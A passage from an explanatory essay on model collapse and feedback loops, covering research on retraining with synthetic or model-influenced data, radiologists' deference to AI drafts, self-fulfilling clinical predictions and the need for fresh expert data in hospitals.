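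The TinyStories runs don't contradict this, because perplexity is an average and can hide a change in one phrase. In one series at a temperature of 0.3, replacement raised perplexity to about 340 by the fourth generation, while accumulation held it at 5.8. But a model that gives the phrase a probability of 1.9% instead of 5% adds only about 0.02 to the average loss at that point in the sentence, which is too little to notice beside the gain from longer training.

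A steady supply of human reports does create a floor. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, describe retraining by an equation in which temperature pulls the model towards common outputs and human data pull it back. Setting the two pulls equal for the "There is a" example gives these long-run frequencies:

| Human share of new data | Frequency the model learns | Frequency in the text it writes |
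|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| 75% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.06% |

The phrase remains in the training set at every share of human data above zero, but when human data are scarce, almost all of its occurrences are in the human-written part. A hospital with 25% human reports would have a stable model that writes the phrase about one twentieth as often as its radiologists do. Whether that is good enough depends on what the phrase introduces. In this example, raising the sampling temperature to 1 would also remove the problem without requiring radiologists, but the model would choose odd words more often.

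Marchi and colleagues concluded that the minimum ratio of human to synthetic data needed to keep retraining stable is higher than earlier work had implied and rises with the number of possible outputs. For n possible outputs, they suggest a ratio slightly above n^2.5 to make the remaining error shrink in proportion to 1/n. With 1,000 outputs, that would mean more than 30 million human records for every synthetic one.

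That figure is a poor basis for a hospital's planning, because the theorem gives an amount that is certain to be enough, which can be far more than a developer needs. For a fair coin and a temperature of 1, its condition requires more than eight human records per synthetic one. Yet in the same equation, a temperature of 1 has no effect, so without training errors any positive ratio of human to synthetic records would bring the model back to the human frequencies. The paper is more useful for showing that the rarest outputs determine how much human data is needed, because a small persistent error can swamp them.

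### What the guarantees assume

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data*, add the quality of the first model to the calculation. They keep the original human dataset in every round and let λ be the number of synthetic records per human record. Retraining is stable if

λ × (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the real data and the best model of the chosen form, while L and α describe how sharply the fit changes near that model. If the model can match the data exactly, ε is zero and λ, the ratio of synthetic to human records, must be below one half. That means more than two human records for every synthetic one. If the match is worse, a larger share of the data must be human.

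This condition is also sufficient but not necessary. In the team's experiments with faces, retraining on half real and half synthetic images gave roughly the same quality as retraining on real images alone. The proof also assumes that each model starts from its predecessor's settings and changes them only a little. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) object that they know of no developer of a leading AI system that retrains this way. But a hospital that updates a purchased model might well do so.

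Accumulation avoids collapse only under regularity conditions, according to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), which cites a 2025 study by Daniel Barzilai and Ohad Shamir. That study covers maximum-likelihood fitting, the family that includes the word-by-word training loss. Regularity conditions typically require that the fit has one clear best answer nearby and that small changes in the data change the fit only slightly. Checking whether a large language model meets them is difficult.

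Zhang and Chen describe a case where keeping old data may not be enough. Many statistical pipelines begin by ranking thousands of variables and discarding all but the most relevant, and a later model cannot use the discarded variables. They tested repeated retraining on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene-expression measurements. As model-generated labels replaced real ones, the ranking changed and predictions got worse, even when the final model learned from real labels. Keeping old data helps if the relevant variables still rank above the rest in the pooled data. If the synthetic labels have already reversed the ranking, accumulating more data only makes the wrong ranking more certain. Including a fixed share of real labels in every round preserves some of the true signal, but the sample never grows large enough to detect a weak signal.

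The amount of synthetic data also matters. Gerstgrasser's theorem assumes that each generation adds the same amount of synthetic data, which reasonably describes a hospital that X-rays about as many patients each year. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, also found that developers who mix in real data must limit how much synthetic data they add to keep the model near the original distribution. Their theory covers only sampling error.

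Hospitals also buy models and exchange data, so one hospital's archive may not protect it from another's errors. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents these exchanges as a network of who learns from whom. Suppose hospital A retrains only on its own model's reports, and hospital B retrains on a preserved human archive plus A's reports. Both models collapse by the paper's definition, because A's errors keep growing and B keeps importing them. If A also trained on the archive, both would remain stable however many times they were retrained. A model that nobody retrains could serve the same purpose as the archive. A hospital would therefore need to know what a seller trains on before buying its reports or model.

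### Why the papers seem to disagree

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) appears to contradict the accumulation result. It proves that training on a mixture of real and synthetic data generally still leads to collapse unless the synthetic fraction shrinks towards zero, and that giving the real data more weight does not generally prevent it.

A small calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose human measurements have a standard deviation of 1, synthetic ones are centred 0.1 too high, and 10% of the training set is synthetic. The average is then 0.01 too high, which adds 0.0001 to the squared error at any sample size. With 1,000 records, the squared sampling error is about 0.001, ten times larger, so the synthetic contribution would go unnoticed. With a million records, the squared sampling error falls to 0.000001, and the synthetic contribution is 100 times larger.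 Adding more data of the same mixture then brings almost no improvement, whereas human data alone would have kept reducing the error. Dohmatob and colleagues call this collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues would not, because they reserve the word for an error that grows without limit over the generations, and this one stays bounded.

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions in use. Four are enough to show how accumulation can pass one test and fail another:

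| Definition of collapse | Does it occur under accumulation? |
|---|---|
| The average error rises above that of training on real data | Yes, in linear regression, though by at most 64% |
| The average error grows without limit | No, in linear regression |
| Extra data improve the model less than extra real data would | Yes, according to Dohmatob and colleagues |
| Rare cases disappear | Unsettled in general |

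The other definitions are a catastrophic rise in average error, variance that shrinks to zero, the loss or blurring of whole groups of cases, and outputs unlike anything in the original data.

Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad and colleagues added synthetic faces to a fixed set of real ones. A standard measure of image error doubled by the fifth generation, then levelled off. Alemohammad's team described this as delaying an inevitable decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data had avoided collapse.

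Definitions can also shift within a paper. The distance in Shumailov and colleagues' bell-curve theorem grows because the average drifts away from its true value, as Schaeffer and colleagues found by splitting the distance into its parts. Readers of the theorem could easily assume that the shrinking variance causes the growth.

The position paper concludes that when models train on accumulating data, their average error will not grow without limit, but some rare cases will disappear at an unknown rate. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation paper, so he is not neutral, which makes the concession about rare cases more persuasive. He and his colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has established how the choice between replacing and accumulating data affects collapse when it is defined by something other than average error. The best-known guarantee for keeping an archive therefore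 does not cover the loss of rare cases, which would worry a radiology department most.

They estimate that developers could train trillions of models on web-scale text before a simple counting process lost all its variety. That estimate is for total collapse in an enormous dataset. The counting formula from Suresh and colleagues shows that a finding with five cases in a hospital's archive can vanish in a few rounds of replacement.

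There is also evidence against the strongest warnings. Xie and Hu write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that researchers generally consider the damage irreversible. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of synthetic data at a much larger scale. Models learned considerably faster from natural text mixed with machine-rephrased versions of it, but machine-written "textbooks" often made them worse, especially when data were limited. Rephrasing probably helps because a human author still supplied the content. The fixed-share results also imply that old errors fade once new human data arrive, so the damage is permanent only if there is no more human data to add.

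Researchers have still not settled on a definition of collapse, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* noted in late 2025 that the field had no general one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes judging a single line of models instead of an average over many, since a developer can afford to train only one. This criterion suits a hospital well. Wu and colleagues use a different definition, which compares each model with one trained on the same amount of natural data.

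### A target that stands still

These results all assume that the distribution being learned stays fixed, and this assumption matters more than any of the percentages to the claim that models depend on fresh expert data. In the regression proof, the true weights never change. Khelifa and colleagues draw new data from the same distribution in every generation, Marchi and colleagues define human data as samples from a "fixed external distribution", and Wu and colleagues study a network in which every model is meant to learn the same population.

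In these theorems, "fresh" data means more samples from the original source. A hospital could set aside a large collection of old reports, release some for each retraining, and meet the conditions of every fixed-share theorem above without hiring another radiologist.

If the right answer changes after the archive closes, a model can settle within 1.64 times its original error of the old answer, which is now wrong. Keeping all the old records also slows the correction, because ten years of them outweigh one year of new ones unless the developer gives the new ones more weight. Including a fixed share of current expert work would add the new answer to the training data, but the proofs don't cover this benefit.

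### Knowing which records are human

A developer can hold the human share at 25% only if it knows which records are human. Dey and Donoho describe models that need no such labels because they train on the original data and every later synthetic batch without distinguishing between them. A hospital can do the same if it began with a purely human archive and deletes nothing. It would need labels to give human reports more weight or cap the synthetic ones. If it bought the archive from someone else, it cannot assume that the original reports were all human.

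Sorting errors can leave a training set with much less human data than the developer intended. If 10% of the reports in an archive are unaided, and a detector accepts 95% of those but also 20% of the model-written ones, only about 35% of the reports it accepts are human. A developer who fills a quarter of the training set with accepted reports then has a true human share of under 9%.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whole collections of text of unknown origin. The test measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences tail off, and how much three small language models differ in their predictability scores for each document. Machine-written text tends to have fewer rare sequences and smaller differences between the scores. The test combines these measurements into a single distance from a reference collection written before generative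 AI was common.

The test ranked collections by how much synthetic text they contained, and did nearly as well on text from held-out families of generators. A simple cut-off initially flagged clean collections about four times as often as intended, and the team had to recalibrate it separately for each kind of text to bring the false-alarm rate close to its target. When the program removed suspicious portions, it could also discard good human text if it removed more than the fraction that was actually synthetic. In a small follow-up experiment, contamination did not measurably reduce the accuracy of models trained on the text, so the team could not show that cleaning it helps.

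This is modest progress from a small study by independent researchers, who used English text and mostly small generators. None of the contaminated text had passed through several generations of retraining. The method also works only on a collection, or a large portion of one, and cannot be used to tell whether a particular report was written by a human.

Radiology is a difficult case for any such method because human reports are already short and repetitive. Myakala and colleagues included clinical writing in their false-alarm tests for this reason. Xie and Hu mention watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that a generator adds to its text so that developers can filter that text out later. Watermarks work only if the drafting software's supplier adds them, and a radiologist who rewrites a draft may remove part of the pattern.

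Hospitals control the software in which radiologists write, so they can log AI use directly, which is simpler than detecting it from the text. Northwestern's system already stores each draft next to the final report. A hospital that keeps such a log permanently and passes it on with the reports can identify every unaided report.

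## When experts' records carry the model's influence

A hospital could keep a permanent log of which reports began as a model's draft, but if the model drafts every report, the hospital has no other new reports to train on. These reports are better than the raw output in the fully synthetic loops because a radiologist has checked and signed each one. However, the radiologist's errors are no longer independent of the model's. If the model's drafts repeatedly lead radiologists to the same mistake, that mistake enters the archive in signed reports.

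### A type of case the model always gets wrong

Suppose a model answers yes or no to one question about each film, and always answers wrongly for one type of case, such as a small pneumothorax at the very top of the lung. Radiologists who read these films unaided get 10% of them wrong. With the model's answer on the screen, they defer to it in a share d of cases and otherwise read the film as they would have done alone. These numbers are illustrative. The share of wrong labels in the new records is

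d + 0.1 × (1 − d)

At d = 0.6 this is 0.6 + 0.04, or 64%. It passes one half when d is about 0.44.

The halfway point matters because a yes-or-no model normally gives whichever answer was more common in similar training cases. If radiologists defer less than 44% of the time, most of the labels are right and the retrained model corrects the error in one round. If they defer more often, the retrained model repeats the error, radiologists see it again, and just as many of the next labels are wrong.

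Testing won't reveal the problem if the hospital takes its test films from the same records. At d = 0.6, the model that gets every one of these films wrong scores 64%, and a model that gets them all right scores 36%.

| How often radiologists defer | Wrong labels | Score of a model that is always wrong | Score of a model that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 28% | 28% | 72% |
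| 40% | 46% | 46% | 54% |
| 60% | 64% | 64% | 36% |
| 80% | 82% | 82% | 18% |

Average figures can hide it too, because deference improves the labels wherever the model is right. At d = 0.6, radiologists would mislabel only 4% of the cases the model gets right, instead of 10%. If the model's blind spot covers 5% of all cases, about 7% of all labels would be wrong, fewer than if radiologists had worked alone. A hospital that audited its reports would correctly conclude that the software had made them more accurate overall, even though most of its records of small pneumothoraces had become wrong.

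Keeping the old archive delays the damage. If new records make up a share s of the relevant training cases and the rest are unaided, wrong labels form the majority only when s × d exceeds 0.44. With d = 0.6, new records would have to make up 74% of the total. A hospital with ten years of unaided records and a steady number of patients would take more than 28 years to reach that share. A developer who trained only on the latest three years of records would reach it in a little over two years.

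### Copying the majority or copying the mix

A model that reproduces the proportions in its training data, instead of giving the most common answer, still recovers when radiologists defer to it, but more slowly. Suppose developers retrain it only on the newest labels, and radiologists still defer 60% of the time. After the first round, the model gives the wrong answer in 64% of these cases. Radiologists now see the right answer in the other 36%, so the next labels are wrong 42% of the time. That rate falls to 29% and then 22% in the following rounds, and eventually settles at the radiologists' own error rate of 10%.

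Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto studied this difference in *Data Feedback Loops* (2023). They analysed systems whose outputs enter the pool of later training data, and tracked a measure of bias, such as gender bias in a model's predictions, over successive rounds of training. The bias grew least when a model's outputs behaved like samples from its training data, a property they call consistent calibration. For such models, the amplification stays within a limit, which is higher when less of the new data comes from people. In their experiments on image classification, labelling the roles of people in pictures, and text generation, models that behaved more like samplers were more stable.

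Drafting software is probably closer to the unstable end, because low temperatures and beam search both favour the most common answer. Developers could change that, but a doctor would not want software designed to give the less likely reading of a film one time in three, even if that made the model easier to correct later.

### Simulations with intensive-care records

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), by Adam, Chang and colleagues in Toronto, contains the most detailed simulations of retraining on influenced labels. The simulations used 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital and a model that predicted which patients would die. The researchers imagined that a false prediction of death would lead doctors to switch a patient from treatment to palliative care. The patient would then die, and the record would seem to confirm the prediction. Their program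 therefore changed a survivor's label to "died" whenever the model predicted death and the doctor trusted it. This matches the deference example, except that only false predictions of death change the labels.

When doctors always trusted the model, its false-positive rate, the share of survivors it predicted would die, kept rising as the team updated it. The rate rose much more slowly when doctors were sceptical. The model's initial false-positive rate mattered much more than the doctors' own.

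The team also compared a model updated every year with one trained on the first two years and then frozen. The updated model did much better with clean labels but worse with influenced labels. Earlier work on clean data had recommended refitting on the past year alone, because that adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system, but with influenced labels this was one of the worst methods. A hospital therefore needs to know how far its labels depend on the model before it can choose a retraining schedule.

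The deterioration did not show in the AUC, the usual measure of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. If every patient's score rises by a similar amount, the order of the patients stays the same and so does the AUC, even though many more survivors now score above the alarm threshold. In one of the simulations, the AUC stayed steady over 50 updates while false positives kept increasing.

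A second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Adam, Chang and colleagues, examined what developers could do about the problem. Simple models deteriorated less than complex ones, which had enough capacity to memorise the false labels. Frequent updates did little harm when the team kept all earlier data, but more when it discarded old records.

Cleaning the labels afterwards was difficult. The team tried several methods that estimate whether each training case helps or harms the model. Some could find randomly mislabelled cases, but they were much worse at finding labels the model had corrupted, and on a set of credit-risk data none did better than chance. This is unsurprising, because the model mislabels similar cases in the same way, so its mistakes don't stand out as random ones do. The crude remedy of deleting every new case in which the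 model had predicted death worked best.

These are worst-case simulations. The 2022 experiments mostly assumed that every false alarm would become a recorded death, but few hospitals would withdraw treatment because of a single score. The simulations show that the loop can run on realistic data and that standard monitoring can miss it, but they don't estimate how fast it runs in any real hospital.

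### When a successful warning makes the model look wrong

Adam's model predicted an event, whereas a report-drafting model imitates a judgement, so retraining affects them differently. A radiologist who defers to a wrong draft copies its error into the record, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. But if a doctor acts on a correct warning and prevents the event, the record shows no event, so the model looks less accurate than it is.

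*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. As an invented example, suppose 100 patients each have a 60% risk, and prompt fluids and drugs halve it. The hospital records 30 events instead of 60, and a retrained model estimates the risk for such patients at 30%. If the hospital sends alerts only above 50%, the next 100 patients get no warning and 60 of them have the event. More effective treatment makes the new records more misleading. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that updating a risk score can make its probabilities wrong when doctors already act on the old score.

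Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. In another hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model estimates a 9% chance of survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients go without it and die, and the retrained model estimates their chance at zero. Even if ECMO has since improved, the hospital will have no records of it helping these patients.

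A harmful model of this kind can pass an accuracy check. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinic that used to offer radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. The clinic now offers it only to the patients a model predicts will live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic withholds it from the people it would have helped. These patients die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and raises the model's AUC. The paper also proves, for a simplified setting, that if a model's probabilities are accurate both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has not changed who does well and so was no use for choosing treatments.

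Real monitoring data are often ambiguous in the same way. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of data, returns may have been falling below the model's predictions. This could mean that care had improved or that the model had become less accurate, and the ratio of actual to predicted returns was not enough to tell which.

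The problem can spread from one model to another. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation study from Mount Sinai in which a model helps doctors prevent sepsis and some of the deaths that would have followed. A new model trained on those patients' records then predicts death less accurately, even if its developers have never used the sepsis model.

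More expert judgement does not fix this, because no doctor observed what would have happened without the warning. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign some hospitals or wards to use the model, and models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. Trials are slow and expensive, and the second method depends on knowing all the important reasons why doctors treated some patients and not others. Fresh data from human experts therefore provides only part of what outcome models need.

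### How much influence researchers have measured

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations and invented examples. One exception is a study of CHARTwatch, a model that since 2020 has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had already expected the deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in 30 and disagreed in 34. Those who agreed were more likely to act, so the alerts did influence later records, but clinicians' trust in the model was far from the blind trust assumed in the worst-case simulations.

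The team then simulated retraining with alerts preventing about one in ten deteriorations, close to the rate it had observed. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than two percentage points, though the losses added up over successive rounds. Leaving out patients who had triggered an alert but stayed well seemed to help. This is the best evidence that the loop can be slow in practice. But it comes from a poster about one hospital, and CHARTwatch predicts events, so the result can't be carried over to models that imitate what doctors write.

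For those models, d is the quantity to measure. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues came close to measuring it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and showed them a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong.

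If a radiologist either adopts the suggestion or reads the film as usual, and films with right and wrong suggestions are equally hard, d is the accuracy with right suggestions minus the accuracy with wrong ones. The last column shows d calculated this way from the published averages.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied deference |
|---|---|---|---|
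| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% |

The 44% threshold falls between the very experienced radiologists and everyone else. That is partly luck, because the threshold assumes a yes-or-no answer and a 10% unaided error rate, while this task had several grades and was evidently harder. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time. Radiologists may also defer more in a laboratory test, where no patient is at risk. Still, the results make 60% a plausible figure for less experienced readers and suggest that a hospital's exposure depends heavily on who checks the drafts.

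Influence can also enter through people whom developers hire specifically to supply human data. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid workers on an online platform to summarise medical abstracts. From the text and records of the workers' keystrokes, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Crowd workers earn more if they finish faster and have no patient to answer to, so the figure is little evidence about doctors, but it does show that paying people for their own writing doesn't guarantee that they wrote it themselves. The rate could now be higher, because language models have become far better and easier to use, or lower, because platforms may have tightened their checks.

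### Whether editing removes the errors

One objection is that experts filter the drafts. Choudhury and Chaudhry (2024) argue in *Large Language Models and User Trust* that a specialist can check a model's output against clinical standards and correct it, so expertise works as a safeguard. They also wrote that self-referential training in healthcare was still only a prospect.

The deference example supports this reply. A model that copies the majority recovers fully as long as radiologists reject its error a little more than half of the time, so editing does not have to be perfect. Adam and colleagues found something similar in 2022 when they compared two models in a simulation. One raised false alarms for 20% of survivors, and people corrected half of those alarms. The other used a stricter threshold and raised false alarms for 10%, with none corrected. About the same number of false labels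 entered the records at first, but the corrected model later performed noticeably better. The stricter threshold removed only borderline errors, while the simulated human correction removed errors of every kind, including those where the model was confidently wrong.

That advantage depends on the simulation's assumption that people catch errors at random. Real radiologists catch obvious errors and miss subtle ones. If a draft leaves out a large pneumothorax (collapsed lung), almost anyone will notice. If it leaves out a faint one, the radiologist might have hesitated even without a draft, and may accept a confident "no pneumothorax". So d is probably low for obvious errors and high for subtle ones, and an average across all reports would be misleading. A department that corrected 80% of its drafts' errors could still have a d close to 1 for one rare finding.

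Time pressure also weakens the filter. Choudhury and Chaudhry point out that careful checking can use up the time the model was supposed to save. A hospital that bought drafting software to read more films has a reason to discourage the slow reading that would keep its archive reliable. As the model improves, checkers find fewer errors per hour, which makes checking harder to justify and harder to do attentively.

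### When the influence reaches beliefs

So far, the model's answer has changed only the radiologist's record, not their opinion. But experts also learn from what they read, and a model could change what they believe before they look at the next film. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a loop of this kind in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. They were thinking of general-purpose AI and the public, but the mathematics applies to any group that consults a system trained on its members' opinions.

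Each person i begins with one noisy but unbiased piece of evidence about some unknown quantity, and receives no more evidence after that. People then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of others they listen to. The AI's output a(t) is a running average of everyone's beliefs, and people mix it into their own:

a(t + 1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × Σ αᵢpᵢ(t)

pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) × Σ Tᵢⱼpⱼ(t) + βᵢ × a(t)

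Here pᵢ is person i's belief, Tᵢⱼ is how much attention i gives to person j, and βᵢ is how much i relies on the AI. The training weight αᵢ is how much i's opinion counts in the AI's data. A low ρ means that the AI updates quickly and follows current opinion closely. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, and the *learning gap* is the distance between that belief and the plain average of all the original evidence, which is the best estimate anyone could make.

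Even without AI the group can miss that average. Suppose there are two groups, one twice as large as the other, and that a link between two people in the same group is four times as likely as a link across groups. The larger group should have 67% of the influence on the final belief, since it has 67% of the evidence. It ends up with 75%, because its members mostly hear one another. Putting an AI into the same example, with everyone giving it half of their attention (β = 0.5), produces these figures from the paper's formula:

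| AI's training weight on the larger group | Larger group's influence, fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 53% |
| 67% | 70% | 68% |
| 90% | 84% | 88% |

With a weight of 67%, the AI helps whether it updates slowly or quickly. With 90% it makes the imbalance worse, and with 50% it overcorrects. Slow updating keeps the result closer to the weight the developer chose, whether or not that weight was a good one, while fast updating pulls it towards opinions that the network has distorted.

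The paper's main theorem concerns whether any range of training weights would reduce the learning gap in every situation a developer might face, when the developer doesn't know how separate the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. Such a range exists if the AI's updating speed, ρ, is below a certain threshold, but there is essentially none above it. A fast AI doesn't always do harm, but no choice of weights is safe without knowing more about the people using it. The theorem assumes that the possible situations include some extremely divided societies. If one group is twice the size of the other, they must include cases where links within a group are more than 40 times as likely as links between groups, though Acemoglu and colleagues describe this condition as sufficient, not necessary.

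They then compare one global system with several local ones, using two topics and groups that each have direct evidence about only one. A local system for each topic, trained on the group that knows about it, brings beliefs closer to the truth on both topics than having no AI. Replacing the local systems with one global system makes beliefs worse on at least one topic, because a single set of weights can't favour both groups of specialists. A hospital group might face this choice if one centre sees most of its patients with a rare lung disease. A model that weights reports by volume would give little importance to the few radiologists who know the disease well.

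The result favours specialised models partly because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that each local system has the right experts in its training data. In practice, somebody has to identify those experts. The paper's model is also purely theoretical, and the people in it never see new evidence. Radiologists get new evidence whenever a CT scan or an operation reveals what an X-ray had shown, and that should pull their beliefs back towards the truth. The paper is therefore most relevant to findings for which such feedback is rare.

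### Recording the expert's view first

One remedy is to ask for the radiologist's opinion before showing the draft. Adam and colleagues (2022) recommend recording the clinician's view before and immediately after they see the prediction, since an opinion given only afterwards may already reflect it. They suggest doing this for a random fraction of patients, because doing it for everyone would disrupt the work. Developers could then exclude the kinds of cases where the model proved unreliable from the training data.

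In radiology, the software could hide the model's draft on selected films until the radiologist had entered a short answer, such as whether there is a pneumothorax, and store that answer separately from the signed report. The final report should still draw on both readings for the patient's benefit, and it may well be more accurate than the first answer. The first answer's advantage for training and testing is that its errors are independent of the model's. In the earlier example, first answers would be wrong 10% of the time instead of 64%, and a model that was always wrong about small pneumothoraces would score 10% on a test built from those answers.

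The two answers also let a hospital measure d instead of guessing it. Suppose the radiologist's first answer differs from the model's on 50 of 1,000 films, and the radiologist switches to the model's answer on 30 of them. The deference rate among disagreements is 60%. Some of those switches will have improved the answer, so the hospital would need later evidence, such as a CT scan, to find out how many were mistakes.

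The hospital must select the films at random. If radiologists could choose when to answer before seeing the model's reading, they might skip the procedure on busy nights or difficult films, when they are presumably most likely to defer to the model. The drawback is that a small random sample will contain few rare findings.

Hiding the draft also can't undo what a radiologist has learned from earlier drafts. Someone who has read "no pneumothorax" in the drafts for hundreds of films with the same faint line may stop finding the line suspicious. Their first answer then repeats the model's error even with the draft hidden, and only evidence the model hasn't influenced, such as the CT scan, would expose it.

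## Why correcting a model requires experts who still practise

Before a hospital can correct a model, someone has to notice that it makes mistakes, work out the right answers and supply enough correct examples to retrain it. A nurse can notice that an alarm goes off too often, but deciding whether a faint line on a chest X-ray is a collapsed lung takes a radiologist or a CT scan, and retraining may take thousands of such decisions.

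### A sepsis alarm in the first weeks of COVID-19

In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier, and nurses were reporting too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

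The nurses were right that alerts had increased, but the increase doesn't show that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, which would have required deciding which patients really had sepsis. They also point out that many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so even a correct alert could have prompted unsuitable care for a patient with COVID-19.

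Davis and colleagues likewise write that the people who use a tool may notice it failing before any monitoring software does. But the nurses were complaining about too many alerts. A drafting model that stops mentioning small pneumothoraces causes no such nuisance, and a radiologist would notice the omission only by still spotting them on the films. Challen and colleagues add that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over.

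Somebody also has to work out why the numbers changed. At Vanderbilt, staff using a model of suicide risk had to assess about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that figure jumped to 136. Davis and colleagues traced the jump to the hospital's decision to apply the model to a much broader group of patients. The figure was still 22 for the original group, so the jump was not evidence that the model had deteriorated.

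Pausing a model is quicker than repairing it. The first version of the Epic model used fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and the company did not release a version that trains on each hospital's own records until November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, it still raised many false alarms, and the study advised hospitals to check it locally even after local training.

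### When the right answer keeps moving

Most changes in medicine are slower than a pandemic. EuroSCORE, a model from 1999, estimates the risk of heart surgery. It soon became outdated because patients' results improved so rapidly, as Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) recount in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. Its successor did not appear until 2012. Other models lose accuracy more slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 intensive-care patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without it.

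A short calculation shows how much fresh data is needed when the right answer keeps changing. Suppose the answer is a single number, such as the risk of death after an operation, and each period it changes by a random amount with variance S. A hospital then collects fresh data with precision q, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate from those data alone. Ten times as many independent cases give ten times the precision.

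Let V be the variance of the model's error just before the new data arrive. Combining the old estimate with the new data adds their precisions, which reduces the variance to 1/(1/V + q). The answer then shifts again and adds S. In the long run the two effects balance:

V = 1/(1/V + q) + S, which rearranges to V² − SV − S/q = 0

The table below gives the solutions for S = 1. The last column is the weight that the best possible update puts on the newest data.

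| Precision of fresh data each period (q) | Long-run error variance (V) | Weight on the newest data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 92% |
| 1 | 1.62 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 3.70 | 27% |
| 0.01 | 10.51 | 10% |
| 0 | grows by 1 each period, without limit | none |

Even a small supply of fresh data limits the error. Cutting the data by 90%, from q = 1 to q = 0.1, little more than doubles the error variance, whereas with no fresh data the variance grows without limit. A large archive only delays this growth. Even if the archive gave the exact answer on the day it closed, the variance would reach 4 after four periods without fresh data, while at q = 0.1 it can be held at 3.70 indefinitely. The theorems on keeping an archive assume that S is zero.

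The weights show how much less old records count in the best update. Jenkins and colleagues note that developers usually either add new data to the old or train on recent data alone, and that neither is likely to be best. If a risk rises steadily over five years and a model gives all five years equal weight, its estimate matches the risk at the middle of the period, so it is two and a half years out of date when the model goes into use.

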